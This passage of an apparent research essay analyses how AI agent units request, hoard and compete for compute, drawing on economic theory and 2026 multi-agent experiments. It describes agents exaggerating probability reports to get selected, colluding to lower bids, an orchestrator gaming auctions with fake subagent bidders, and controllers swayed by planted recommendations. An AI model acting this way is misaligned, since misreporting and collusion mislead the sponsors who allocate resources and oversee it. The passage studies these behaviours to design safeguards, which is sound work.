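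Zhou and colleagues also tested teams of coding agents with different strategies. A team that ran as many agents as possible in parallel scored only 3, because messages between the agents used up much of the budget. A team that adjusted the number of parallel agents to its remaining credits scored 8. A cautious team that worked step by step also scored 8, but took far longer. Budget information may therefore help agents that also have a strategy for using it, at least on jobs large enough to divide. However, the models date from 2025, and Nabi and colleagues found no benefit from asking a single agent to plan around its budget.

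Ramp suggests that models may disregard cost because training does not reward them for being frugal. None of these experiments tested this by comparing models trained with and without a penalty for using compute.

### Keeping an allowance or giving it away

In *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026), four identical agents each knew some of the facts needed for a decision. Each agent could open one message from another agent, and could either keep this reading allowance or transfer it to a colleague. An agent that collected enough allowances could read all the facts and tell the others what it concluded.

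Most Qwen3.8-27B agents gave their allowance away, so they had no fixed tendency to keep what they held. In about a third of the runs, one agent became a hub that read everything. Allowing transfers raised the accuracy of the group's decisions from 50% to 68%.

The transfer rate was 61% for Qwen3.8-27B and 37% for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but below 3% for the other four models. These low rates aren't evidence of hoarding, because an agent that kept its allowance could use it to read a message itself. The agent may also never have considered a transfer, just as Ramp's agent never used its request tool.

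An agent also lost nothing by giving up its allowance and letting a colleague read the messages, because the group submitted one joint answer. Departments that have their own targets and must defend their own budgets can lose something by giving up theirs.

The generous agents also used a lot of tokens. A self-organizing group used as many tokens as about 21 agents working alone, and nearly twice as many as a group whose hub agent was assigned by the researchers. Self-organizing groups used roughly two-thirds of their tokens on coordination, mostly negotiating transfers and waiting for the hub. An auditor who looked only at the reading allowances would have seen that the group shared its resources well, but would have missed its heavy token use.

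Unspent tokens are even weaker evidence of hoarding. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents up to 5 million tokens to turn their own abilities into something cheap to run at scale. In 21 of the 60 runs, the agent used up the budget before declaring itself finished. In another run, the agent handed in a partial set of answers with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. It had stopped too early, and it could not have saved the remainder for later.

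### Controlling spending during a run

If agents don't limit their own spending, a sponsor could let another model decide when to stop them. Ramp tested six models in this role on 100 runs that had reached their limit. Half would have succeeded with more tokens and half would have failed. Each model saw a record of the work, including the files changed and tests run, but not the agent's own opinion of its progress. It earned one point for extending a run that succeeded, nothing for extending one that failed, and half a point for stopping a run. It should therefore have approved an extension only when success was more likely than failure.

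The six controllers decided correctly in 49% to 67% of cases, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did clearly better than chance. The article's table implies that each controller approved between 53% and 59% of cases, although the text describes four of them as approving almost every case. The controllers mainly struggled to tell good cases from bad ones. They made no mistakes when they were given each task's true probability of success.

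The controllers were also easy to influence. A short recommendation from "a colleague" raised their accuracy to between 64% and 100% when it was right, and lowered it to between 6% and 52% when it was wrong. An orchestrating agent that reads a unit's argument for more resources might be just as easy to sway. Unlike the sponsor in Niskanen's model, these controllers could see plenty of evidence, but they used it poorly.

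Microsoft's TokenOps controls spending during a run with fixed rules, not a language model's judgment. Before each model call, it checks how much the whole run has spent. At about 80% of the budget, it switches to a cheaper model and tells the agent to answer from what it already has. It can shorten or refuse a call whose highest possible cost would exceed the remaining budget, and it halts the run at the limit. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) uses a gentler version for research on reasoning. At 90% of the budget, its software tells the agent to finish, and if the agent doesn't, the software submits the latest available answer.

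Fixed rules can fail too. In an early version of TokenOps, a research agent and an agent that summarized its findings shared a $2 budget, but each kept its own count of spending, so together they could have spent $4 while each appeared to be within the limit. Microsoft fixed this by recording all spending in one shared ledger.

In 27 trials, TokenOps cut the average cost of a run from $0.068 to $0.014, and the number of runs that finished within budget rose from 18 to 26. These figures come from the developer and don't measure whether the answers were correct. A spending limit can stop a run that has become too expensive, but it doesn't measure whether the last part of the spending was worthwhile.

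### Implications for units that compete for renewed budgets

These experiments give little evidence that current agents want large budgets for their own sake. The agents failed to ask for more even when they needed it, which fits neither budget maximization nor padding. Their spending resembles that of Niskanen's zealot, but a zealot would also seek a larger budget, and these agents did so only when the software forced them to choose.

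The agents also showed little sign of maximizing slack or building in large safety margins, since they tended to underestimate what they would need. Cyert and March's account fits better, because the agents focused on the task and neglected its cost. But unlike the firms in that account, the agents didn't start looking for savings even when they knew high spending would lower their grade.

All of this evidence comes from agents whose allowance disappeared when the task ended, so they had no future budget to protect and did not compete with other units for one. Agents that behaved this way in the tests could still hoard if they had to protect and compete for a renewed budget. The tested models are also older than the best ones now available.

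A unit that is indifferent to cost could still end up with a growing budget if allocations depended on past spending. Suppose a sponsor sets each month's budget at 10% above the previous month's spending, and the unit always spends all it receives. Its budget would more than triple in a year, even if the unit never asked for more and had no preference for a large budget. A test of whether it asks for too much would not detect this growth.

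An evaluator could study longer-lived units by running groups of agents for 20 rounds, giving each agent its own allowance from a shared pool, letting it keep notes between rounds, and scoring it on its own work. Half of the groups would receive the same allowances every round, while agents in the other half would have their next allowance cut by whatever they left unspent. If only the second half began to run pointless jobs late in each round, the cut would be the cause. Agents might need training over many such sequences before they learned to protect their budgets, so a negative result from untrained agents would not rule out the behavior in trained ones.

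## When separate requests add up to accumulation by the whole organization

A unit's growing budget makes the whole organization larger only if the organization can obtain more of what the unit wants. Suppose the 25 units in the earlier example share 2,500 GPUs and together ask for 3,250. If the supply is fixed, the requests only cause congestion, so jobs wait or units get less than they asked for. If the organization can buy or rent more GPUs, a purchaser may treat the missing 750 as a shortage and order them, and the organization then accumulates GPUs.

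Many pools are fixed in the short run but can be expanded later. An organization that owns its chips may wait months for a delivery, so congestion this month leads it to buy chips that expand the pool next year. An organization that buys tokens from a supplier may never have a queue, because its pool grows with each call until it reaches a spending limit.

### Units that share one bill

Barry Weingast, Kenneth Shepsle and Christopher Johnsen's influential paper *The Political Economy of Benefits and Costs* (1981) explains how separate requests increase total spending. It describes a legislature that pays for local projects out of national taxes. A district that gets a new harbor enjoys most of the benefit but pays only its share of the tax, so its representative wants a bigger harbor than the district would pay for alone. The more districts share the bill, the bigger the harbor each of them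 wants. If the legislators approve one another's projects, all of them are too large.

The same arithmetic applies to units that share the cost of a pool. Suppose a unit's xth GPU does work worth 100 − x dollars a day and costs the organization $50 a day. A unit that pays the full price takes 50 GPUs, because the next one would be worth less than it costs. If 25 units split the total bill equally, a unit pays only $2 a day for each GPU it adds, so it takes 98.

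| Units sharing the bill | Price each unit faces | GPUs each unit takes | Gain per unit after paying its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | 50 | $1,250 |
| 2 | $25 | 75 | $938 |
| 5 | $10 | 90 | $450 |
| 25 | $2 | 98 | $98 |

The 25 units end up with 2,450 GPUs when 1,250 would have been best, and they lose over nine-tenths of the possible gain. No unit can fix this alone. A unit that went back to 50 GPUs would give up work worth $1,248 a day, but its share of the bill would fall by only $96.

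Nobody in this example lies, wants a large budget or leaves a GPU idle. The 98th GPU does real work, worth $2 a day, so usage records would not reveal the problem. The same is true of Niskanen's budget maximizer.

Whether AI units are in this position depends on how their sponsor scores them. If a unit is scored only on its own output, GPUs are free to it, so it takes 100, and its work is then worth no more to the organization than it costs. A unit scored on the whole organization's profit has reason to stop at 50. But one unit's choices may affect that profit too little, compared with everything else that affects it, for training to pick up the effect.

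The argument explains why a total can be too large, but the total stops growing once each unit has 98 GPUs. Growth that continues from one period to the next needs a different mechanism.

### A model of repeated margins

Let U be the number of GPUs the organization's work needs and K the number it holds. Units add a margin m to their requests. Each period, the organization buys a share s of the GPUs that units requested but didn't get, and returns a share q of its idle GPUs to the supplier.

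If units add the margin to what they need, they request (1 + m)U in total, and next period's holdings are

K + s[(1 + m)U − K] − q(K − U)

Holdings settle where purchases equal returns, with a surplus of

U × m × s / (s + q)

With m = 0.3, s = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the surplus is 25% of true need, so an organization that needs 2,500 GPUs ends up with 3,125. In every later period, it buys about 62 GPUs to meet requests and hands back about 62 idle ones.

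Now suppose that units add the margin to what they already hold, so that they request (1 + m)K. Next period's holdings are

K + s × m × K − q(K − U)

When s × m is larger than q, holdings grow without limit. With the same numbers, s × m is 0.15, and the growth rate falls toward 0.15 − 0.1, or 5% a period. Doubling q to 0.2 caps holdings, but at four times what the organization needs.

| Period | Margin on need, q = 0.1 | Margin on holdings, q = 0.1 | Margin on holdings, q = 0.2 |
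|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 1 | 2,875 | 2,875 | 2,875 |
| 2 | 3,025 | 3,269 | 3,231 |
| 5 | 3,119 | 4,572 | 4,197 |
| 10 | 3,125 | 7,217 | 5,509 |
| 20 | 3,125 | 14,900 | 7,311 |
| Limit | 3,125 | None | 10,000 |

The three columns are identical after one period, so a sponsor that reviewed only the first round of purchases could not tell a harmless margin from the start of unlimited growth. Each unit's request also looks equally modest in all three, at 30% above some baseline, but whether the growth continues depends on which baseline the units use.

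A unit might well use its holdings as the baseline. An agent writing next quarter's request can easily look up its current allocation, but working out its true need takes effort, and evidence from Lin and colleagues suggests that current models do it badly. The models they tested guessed too low, though, and a unit that relied on such a guess would have a negative m. The margin m and the values of s and q are assumptions about AI units.

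The return rate q depends on what the organization holds. Rented GPUs can go back to the supplier within hours, but an organization that owns its chips may have no easy way to get rid of them, and q could then be close to zero. Moving idle GPUs between units doesn't reduce K, although it helps if it happens before the purchaser counts the unmet requests.

The organization also returns surplus GPUs only if they look idle. Suppose q is 0.2, but units fill half of their surplus with low-value work, like the agents that kept spending tokens until something stopped them. The organization then gives back only a tenth of the true surplus each period, and the results match the second column of the table instead of the third.

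Growth in the work can also hide the accumulation. If true need rises by 10% a period and units add their margin to holdings, with q at 0.1, the organization eventually holds twice what it needs. From then on, its holdings and its work both grow by 10% a period, so comparing their growth rates would not reveal the excess.

In practice, the growth can't go on forever, because the money runs out and s has to fall. That may take longer at a company convinced that its internal use of compute pays for itself.

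### Agents competing for a fixed supply

Several groups of researchers have put language-model agents in front of a shared supply to see what they ask for. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, ran a contest for the computing power of one server. Five agents, which produced images, text, video, code and speech, each asked for between 2 and 8 teraflops (trillions of operations a second) in each of five rounds. The server had 20. If the requests came to 20 or less, every agent got what it asked for. If they came to more, the server multiplied each request by

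(20 / total requested)²

Five requests for 4 would give every agent 4. Five requests for 8 would give every agent 2 and waste half the server.

Some agents had instructions to prioritize the quality of their own work over avoiding this throttling. Others had the opposite priority, and a third group had both goals without a ranking. Requests caused less throttling when the instructions did not rank quality first, but some throttling remained in every condition, even though the agents received a report on allocations and losses after every round. Some agents kept their requests high and left it to the others to cut back.

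This is unsurprising given the rule, because an agent that cares only about getting as much computing power as possible should ask for 8 whatever the others do. If the other four ask for 4 each, it receives about 5.6 by asking for 8, and if they all ask for 8, any smaller request would leave it with less than 2. The experiment therefore shows that agents with a stake in their own output often respond to a strong incentive to over-request, and that instructions weaken the response, but not what the agents would ask for if a large request gained them nothing.

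In another of these experiments, three agents queued for a single GPU. Each had a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage, and could afford the GPU only during the first 20 hours, when it was cheap. An agent that finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue. In four of six trials the first agent, A, moved C ahead of B, and C often did the same for A. When moving another agent was free, A and C tended to use all 20 cheap hours, and B never finished.

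Huang and colleagues count this as monopolization, and it was certainly bad for B. But if the agents had kept to the original order, their three first stages would have taken 18 of the 20 hours, leaving too few for any second stage, and no job would have been finished. The alliance finished two. Capturing a fixed pool changes who gets the resource and may raise or lower the organization's output, but it doesn't change how much the organization holds.

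### Overload among agents that can't coordinate

In Mori and Johnson (2026), *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, three or four agents chose in each round whether to request one place in a system that had room for one or two. An agent gained a point if it requested a place and the system had room for all the requests, or if it held back and the system was overloaded. Otherwise it lost a point. Groups of larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for groups of smaller models. The runs differed in ways other than model size, so capability may not be the cause.

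Mori and Johnson compare these rates with those of agents that request at random, with a probability equal to the number of places divided by the number of agents. Such agents would overload the system in 26% of rounds with three agents and one place, and in 31% with four agents and two places. This standard is demanding because the scoring gives an agent no reason to avoid overload for the group's sake. If three agents each requested the single place at random, at a rate where none could raise its own score by changing its rate, each would request it half the time and they would overload the system in 50% of rounds. With four agents and two places, the figure would be about 57%. The smaller models overloaded the system about as often as these self-interested agents would, and the larger models did so more often.

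The "tribes" in the study are clusters of agents that a statistical program sorted by behavior into aggressive, conservative and opportunistic types. The agents could not communicate, so the tribes are not alliances.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, ran a similar game with seven agents built on small, old language models. Each model saw only a string of digits representing recent demand and predicted the next digit. An outside program turned the prediction into a probability of requesting access. When there were places for fewer than about half the agents, random requests caused the least overload. With more places, agents that used different models and adapted to their results almost never overloaded the system. When places were scarce, overload fell if the outside program sorted the agents into groups, but this doesn't show that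 agents form groups by themselves.

With a single place, the system was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, while the agents that followed their model's predictions won 84.2% of the time. An agent also wins by holding back from an overloaded system. It could have won by getting access in at most 8.5% of rounds, so at least about nine-tenths of those wins went to agents that received nothing. Johnson nonetheless presents the result as a few individuals profiting from collective failure.

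The result about scarcity matters more for accumulation because it suggests that adding capacity can fix congestion even if the agents keep making requests in the same way. An organization that can enlarge its pool may therefore solve the problem by buying more capacity, and see no reason to ask whether better coordination would also have worked.

### Drawing down a shared reserve

Unlike with a server, what agents take from a reserve today reduces what they can take tomorrow. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated four electricity users who had surplus power by day and needed power at night. They could store power privately, contribute some to a shared reserve, cut their own use or draw on the reserve. The reserve refilled by itself, fastest at a middle level and more slowly when nearly full or nearly empty. In each run, all four users were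 copies of the same model, either GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3.

All three models preserved the reserve as long as total demand did not exceed the reserve's fastest refill rate. When demand was 20% higher than that rate, every group drew the reserve below the level at which it refills fastest, on average within five to seven rounds, and had less power later. Over the first 12 rounds, requests averaged 1.21 times the fastest refill rate, which almost exactly matches demand, so the groups may have drained the reserve largely by asking for what they needed each night. However, the three models' averages ranged from 1.04 to 1.48, and the highest is well above demand.

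Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated that purely selfish users would have preserved the reserve if they valued each round at 95% of the one before. The groups behaved like users who cared much less about the future, which hurt the same agents that drew from the reserve.

The agents were instructed to maximize their own operational continuity, with no mention of preserving the reserve. The experiment shows what agents do with such a goal once they have it, but gives no evidence that a unit with an ordinary job would acquire it. The agents also couldn't communicate or see what the others had taken. The reserve is more like a shared pot of money or tokens than computing hardware, because running a GPU tonight doesn't use it up for tomorrow.

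### Idle capacity next to rejected jobs

Agents can also leave part of a pool unused while some of them go without. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, 16 agents each had one job to finish before a deadline. In each round, an agent could send its job to server A or server B, or wait. Server A could process six jobs a round and server B could process two.

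In one version, both servers worked throughout, and the agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 agents, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, chose server A. The ten that A rejected then all switched to server B, and the eight that B rejected all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups. The agents finished sooner when they couldn't see the counts.

In the main experiments, A broke down and then recovered while its status report still listed it as unavailable. Few agents tried A again unless their instructions explained that it might recover. To test what happens after one agent discovers the recovery, Ezaki and colleagues had one agent succeed at A and told the nine remaining agents about it. When their instructions included the explanation, all nine agents running Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A in all 24 trials. Each time, six succeeded, three failed,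 and B went unused. Any one of the nine would have been certain to succeed by switching to B, but had only a two-in-three chance at A.

The groups would have completed more jobs if fewer agents had made the same choice. In an earlier test, where nobody had yet succeeded at A and 12 agents had jobs left, 99% of the Haiku agents tried A, and their groups completed an average of 6.1 of a possible eight jobs. Only 58% of the Luna agents tried A, and their groups completed an average of 7.5. All five models in the study left some capacity unused after a shared success. Giving each agent a different number, with no instruction about how to use it, spread the requests better and raised completions for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

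This experiment comes closest to showing how a shortage that doesn't exist could lead to a purchase. There were nine jobs and room for eight, so only one job lacked a place, but a purchaser who counted rejections would find three. If the purchaser added three places at A, all nine agents would succeed and nobody would complain. The organization would have 11 places for nine jobs, although no agent had padded a request or added a margin.

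### The missing evidence on growth

That purchase is hypothetical, because in all five studies the researchers fixed the capacity and the agents could not enlarge it. The electricity users could store power in their reserve but couldn't expand it. The studies test congestion, depletion and poor use of existing capacity. None shows an organization enlarging its holdings, and none measures how readily a purchaser responds to unmet requests or how much idle capacity is returned.

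Official guidance has begun to address how groups of agents can capture shared infrastructure. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, covers this among other risks. The main distinction in its framework is between three settings: one organization governs all the agents, several organizations share an environment under agreed rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

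In the model, who could stop the growth depends on whether the GPUs are used by one organization, shared by several, or rented on the open market. A single organization can decide how many unmet requests to buy capacity for and how quickly to return idle GPUs. If several organizations share a cluster, none of them can take back another's idle GPUs without an agreement. On the open market, a supplier that sells capacity by the hour has little reason to ask whether the buyer needs it.

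An experiment could supply the missing step by letting the pool grow. Researchers could give each agent in a group its own allocation and tasks whose compute needs are known and stay constant for 20 or more periods. A purchasing agent would see the unmet requests and could buy more capacity. The instructions would not mention continuity, growth or keeping resources, so they could not be the source of those aims. The organization would be accumulating compute if its holdings kept rising while need stayed constant.

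Varying the setup would then help find the cause. Half of the groups would see their current holdings when writing requests, and the other half would see only what their past tasks had used. If only the first half kept growing, the cause would be adding the margin to current holdings instead of past use. In further runs, a simple program could replace the purchasing agent and move idle capacity to any unit that needed it before buying more. If the growth stopped even though the requests stayed the same, the cause would be the purchasing.

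Real organizations could look for the same pattern in their purchase records. For each large order of GPUs, they would need to know which requests prompted it, how many suitable GPUs were idle elsewhere that day, and how the new ones were being used six months later. An order placed before the requests would suggest a central plan, perhaps to get a bulk discount or to allow for a year's delivery time. If idle GPUs could have made the order unnecessary, that would be better evidence that separate requests had increased the organization's total holdings.

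Such records would miss units that keep all their GPUs busy with work of little value, as in the shared-bill example. To detect these units, an organization could reduce the allocations of randomly chosen units for a few weeks and measure how much useful output it loses.

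## Internal prices, markets and auctions for compute

In the shared-bill example, the 25 units took too many GPUs because each paid only a small part of what its GPUs cost. If the sponsor charged every unit the full price, each would compare its next GPU with whatever else the same money could buy, and would stop at the number that is best for the organization. The sponsor wouldn't need to know what the GPUs were for.

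Without a price, a unit loses nothing by exaggerating how much compute it needs. *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* notes that when a scheduler divides a machine by weights, users have a strong incentive to always ask for the highest weight. But a price affects a unit's choices only if the unit has another use for the money or is scored lower for spending it. The agents that ignored Ramp's token counter might well have ignored a price too, until their money ran out.

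### Hirshleifer's rule and the cost of idle GPUs

A transfer price is the price one part of an organization charges another for an internal resource. In *On the Economics of Transfer Pricing* (1956), the economist Jack Hirshleifer concluded that this should be the market price if the resource has a competitive outside market, and otherwise the marginal cost, which is the cost of supplying one more unit. A department that pays this price and maximizes its own profit then buys the amount that is best for the whole organization.

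Marginal cost is an awkward basis for pricing a cluster's compute because most of the cost is fixed. Suppose 2,500 GPUs cost $45 a day each whether or not they run, plus $5 for electricity when they do. If 500 are idle, using one more costs $5 a day, but charging $5 for each GPU in use would recover only $10,000 of the $122,500 daily bill. If the sponsor instead divides the whole bill among the 2,000 GPUs in use, the price is $61.25 each. Some units then cut back or rent elsewhere. If use falls to 1,500 GPUs, the price rises to $80, which drives away more units and leaves more GPUs idle. Computing centers have long had to set such prices, though *Microeconomics and the Market for Computer Services* (1973) complained that too few of their directors realized they were operating in a marketplace.

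One solution is a price that stays at $5 while GPUs are idle and, once the cluster is full, rises until units want no more than 2,500 GPUs. The average price then helps the sponsor decide when to buy more. *Incentive Engineering* argues that the long-run price of processor time should reflect the outside cost of adding processors, because owners could profit by adding more if the price were much higher than that cost. In the example, the sponsor would add GPUs only if the price averaged more than $50, however many requests went unmet. This argument assumes that units pay real money, since the sponsor can't use an average price of 50 credits to judge whether a $50 GPU is worth buying.

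### Sutherland's auction at Harvard

The earliest computing market that AuYoung, Buonadonna and colleagues (2008), in *Two Auction-Based Resource Allocation Environments*, know of is the one Ivan Sutherland described in *A Futures Market in Computer Time* (1968). It allocated time on Harvard's PDP-1 computer:

1. Each user had an allotment of an artificial currency called yen, and more important projects had larger allotments.
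2. A user booked a future period by bidding yen for it on a public schedule.
3. Another user could take over the booking by bidding more, which released the first user's yen for another bid.
4. After the session, the yen became available to the same user again.

A user who booked time therefore gave up the chance to book something else in the meantime. Sutherland, who designed the system and observed it on only one machine, reported that the price followed demand, important projects got better access, and use did not rise and fall over the month, as it often did under monthly budgets.

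The idea did not spread. *Why Markets Could (But Don’t Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* (Shneidman, Ng and colleagues) explains that the pricing research of the 1960s was short-lived because the schemes were complicated for what they achieved and most users of a shared computer cooperated under one owner. Researchers have returned to the idea every few years. *Spawn* (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992), for example, was a market for idle time on networked workstations.

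### Google's market for cluster space

Google's internal market, which Stokely, Winget and colleagues (2009), in *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters*, describe, sold long-term quotas of processors, memory and disk in particular clusters. An auction worked as follows:

1. Google gave engineering teams budget dollars.
2. It set a starting price for each resource in each cluster by multiplying the real cost by a weight that rose with use. The weight rose steeply in crowded clusters, so the gap between 80% and 99% use mattered far more than the gap between 15% and 40%.
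3. Each team listed the bundles it would accept, such as the same machines in either of two clusters, and the most it would pay. Teams could also offer quota for sale.
4. A program picked the cheapest acceptable bundle for each team, or nothing if every bundle cost too much, and added up the demand.
5. Where demand exceeded supply, the program raised the price and repeated the calculation until no shortage remained. Every winner paid the same unit price for the same resource.

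Google ran six of these auctions over several months. Prices rose in crowded clusters, and most teams that bought quota bought it in underused ones. Some large teams sold their quota in crowded clusters and moved, while others paid a large premium to stay. Without the market, a central planner would have had to guess how much engineering work each move would take. Stokely and colleagues report that overall use of the clusters improved significantly, but they give no before-and-after figure.

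Teams also learned to profit from price differences between successive auctions. Google responded with a budgeting process meant to discourage hoarding and overestimating, so the market alone did not stop either. Charging teams for reserved memory also did little to shrink the safety margins that Rzadca and colleagues later measured.

Bidders can exploit an auction's rules as well. AuYoung and colleagues ran an auction called Mirage for 148 wireless sensors at an Intel laboratory. Winners paid what they bid, and a program accepted bids in order of price per sensor-hour. One user bid 1,590 credits for 97 sensors for 32 hours, or about 0.51 per sensor-hour. A rival bid 130 credits for only 40 sensors for four hours, or 0.81 per sensor-hour, so the program accepted that bid first. The 97-sensor bid no longer fit, and the rival won the other 57 sensors with two more bids totaling six credits.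 The rival paid an average of 0.35 per sensor-hour, less than the 0.51 the losing bidder had offered.

### Pivot payments

Economists have designed payments that remove the reason for such tactics, at least in theory. Edward Clarke described one version in 1971 and Theodore Groves a general family in *Incentives in Teams* (1973). In Clarke's version, each unit makes a pivot payment equal to the value that its presence costs the others:

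payment = best total the others could get without the unit − total the others get with it

Suppose a cluster has two free slots, and units A, B and C value one slot at 10, 7 and 4. The sponsor gives the slots to the two highest bidders.

| Unit | Value of a slot | Others' total without the unit | Others' total with the unit | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 14 | 10 | 4 |
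| C | 4 | 17 | 17 | 0 |

A and B each pay 4 because each keeps C out. B gains 3 by bidding 7 and would gain the same by bidding 5 or 9. If B bid 3, it would lose the slot and gain nothing. If C bid 8, it would win but pay 7 for a slot worth only 4 to it.

In general, a unit can't do better than bid honestly, because its gain is its own true value plus the value the others report, minus an amount its bid can't change. An honest bid leads the sponsor to maximize the sum of those two values. Weitzman's bonus also rewards honesty, but pivot payments deal with several units competing for the same resource.

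Google rejected this approach because the calculation becomes too hard when there are many possible bundles. Winners could also pay different prices for the same resource, which makes prices less informative.

### Credits, collusion and copies of one model

The proof assumes that a unit values a credit equally whether it spends it now or later. Suppose C holds 12 credits that expire tonight and has nothing else to buy. It can bid all 12, displace B and pay 7 for a slot. B will also lose to C if it expects each credit to buy twice as much value next week and therefore bids only 3.5 today. AuYoung and colleagues note that such payment rules lose much of their advantage when auctions repeat and conditions change.

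Units can also collude. If C agrees to bid zero, A and B pay nothing and can share the eight credits they save. Collusion can also give slots to the wrong units. Suppose D needs both slots and values the pair at 10, while E and F value one slot each at 2. If E and F both bid 10, they win. Each pays nothing because the other's bid alone equals D's, so neither appears to reduce the value the others receive. The organization gets work worth 4 instead of 10. An orchestrator could do this alone by registering two subagents as separate bidders.

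Copies of one model might not need an agreement to collude. If A, B and C run the same model and all decide to report half their values, A and B still win but pay 2 each instead of 4. In theory, honest bidding is best when the other bids are fixed, but a copy may reasonably expect the others to reason as it does.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, observed language-model agents lowering their bids together under a different rule, the Kelly mechanism. Each agent pays its bid and receives a share of the resource equal to its share of all bids. If one agent values the whole resource at 2, another values it at 1, and both bid selfishly, the first agent gets two-thirds of it and the total value is 1.67 out of a possible 2. In general, selfish bidding can lose up to a quarter of the possible value.

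In one test, two agents each valued the whole resource at 2. Selfish agents would each bid 0.5 and gain 0.5, and agents told to consider only the current round settled on bids like these. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the resource but gains 0.9. Yao and colleagues explained this to other agents and told them to signal cooperation through low bids and punish a rival that exploited them. Those agents lowered their bids together.

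This is evidence that agents can carry out a collusive strategy they are given, but only weak evidence that they would find one unprompted. Agents told to maximize their gain over many rounds changed their bids slowly and cautiously. Groups of agents that could see only the total of all bids behaved erratically and did not reach the cooperative result, so a sponsor could make collusion harder by publishing only the total.

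Yao and colleagues treat the low-bid outcome as the best one, but they count only the bidders' gains. Inside one organization the payments are transfers, and both agents get half the resource whether they bid high or low. The sponsor, however, loses information when total bids fall from 1.0 to 0.2. If it used the price to decide when to buy compute, it might conclude that compute was plentiful.

### Paying for truthful reports

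*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* also uses pivot payments, in its audited pivot scoring. Six agents each propose an answer or a document and report the probability that it is relevant, and the two with the highest reports are selected. The study held each agent's belief fixed and changed what the agent stood to gain. When selection was rewarded, agents raised their reports by an average of 0.22, and 96% of those that could cross the cutoff by exaggerating did so.

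Rewarding only accuracy still left 52% crossing the cutoff. An agent that believes 0.70 when the cutoff is 0.75 can reach it by exaggerating by 0.05. The penalty is the square of the exaggeration, or only 0.0025, while the reward for selection is much larger. Audited pivot scoring therefore subtracts the reward for selection, charges a pivot payment, and pays for accuracy and for results that a random audit confirms.

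When a tool showed agents the expected payoff of each possible report, 0.8% crossed the cutoff under this scheme, compared with 75% under accuracy rewards alone. Under a simpler scheme without the pivot payment, 2.1% crossed, but the simpler scheme reproduced the honest selection more often, in 92.5% of cases compared with 85.5%. In tests with simulated errors, the pivot payment helped more when agents calculated their payoffs imprecisely.

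These results depend on agents that respond to a stated payoff and can use a calculator. The scheme also does not handle collusion or benefits that the sponsor can't see. Applying it to compute would add another problem, because the audits have to cover rejected candidates too. Checking whether a rejected document was relevant takes little work, but an auditor would have to run an unfunded experiment to find out whether it would have worked.

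### Central allocation and lobbying

A sponsor can also move resources between units without auctioning them. Jeremy Stein made the case for this in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (1997). A bank deals with each borrower separately, but a headquarters can move money from an acceptable project in one division to a better one in another. If unit A's next ten GPUs would each add $80 of work a day and unit B's last ten each add $20, moving ten GPUs from B to A adds $600 a day without buying more GPUs. Headquarters needs to rank the projects correctly, which is easier when it oversees a few similar ones.

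*The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (2000), by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, explains how weak divisions of a company can get too much capital. Division managers can spend their time on productive work or on improving their bargaining position, for example by looking for other jobs. Managers of weak divisions give up less when they work on their bargaining position, because their productive work is worth less. Headquarters has to offer them something to stay, and a chief executive may prefer to give them a larger investment budget rather than cash.

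An AI unit can't threaten to take another job, so this part of the argument doesn't apply. But a unit with little useful work to do gives up little by using tokens on appeals. A sponsor may listen, as Ramp's controllers did when a colleague made a recommendation.

*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) proposes a version of central allocation for AI research. A human "mayor" issues a call with a budget. Lead agents in competing labs decide whether to apply, three judging agents score the proposals independently, and the best ones receive compute. The mayor controls the calls, the invitations, the review and the total supply, but doesn't tell agents what to study. Unspent credit returns to the pool, so a lab can't build up a balance, though it also earns no credit by finishing under budget.

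In a first deployment, about 150 proposals produced a few tens of projects. One lab reported training a language model to the same quality with about 30% less compute, but the labs that tested the claim disagree, and no outside reviewers have examined the papers. Even if the result holds up, it would not show that competing for grants works better than other arrangements, because Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their system with a central planner or with unorganized agents using the same compute.

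They also point out that writing a proposal takes an agent very little effort, which should worry any sponsor that doesn't set a price. One small call for proposals drew nearly a hundred. They suggest an application fee, a limit on proposals from each lab or a quick first screening, but have not chosen among these.

A sponsor can avoid strategic bids altogether by estimating the value of compute itself. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *ZEBRA*, do this for the phases of a single job, such as planning and revising a program. A language model estimates how quality rises with spending x in each phase, using the curve

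quality = a(1 − e^(−bx))

where a is the highest quality the phase can reach and b is how quickly it gets there. A solver then finds the split at which another dollar adds the same quality in every funded phase. This common value is called the shadow price, and it plays the role of a market price although nobody bids. With $10 to spend, if planning has a = 0.5 and b = 1, and revision has a = 1 and b = 0.25, planning gets about $2.55 and revision $7.45.

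On 150 programming tasks with half the usual budget, this method kept 94.4% of the quality achieved with an unlimited budget. Asking a language model to split the budget directly kept 88.1%. So a model can be more useful for estimating values than for allocating the budget. But the phases had no separate stake in the result, and the tests used older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The method also divides a fixed budget and does not test whether that budget is too large.

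### Limits on saved credits

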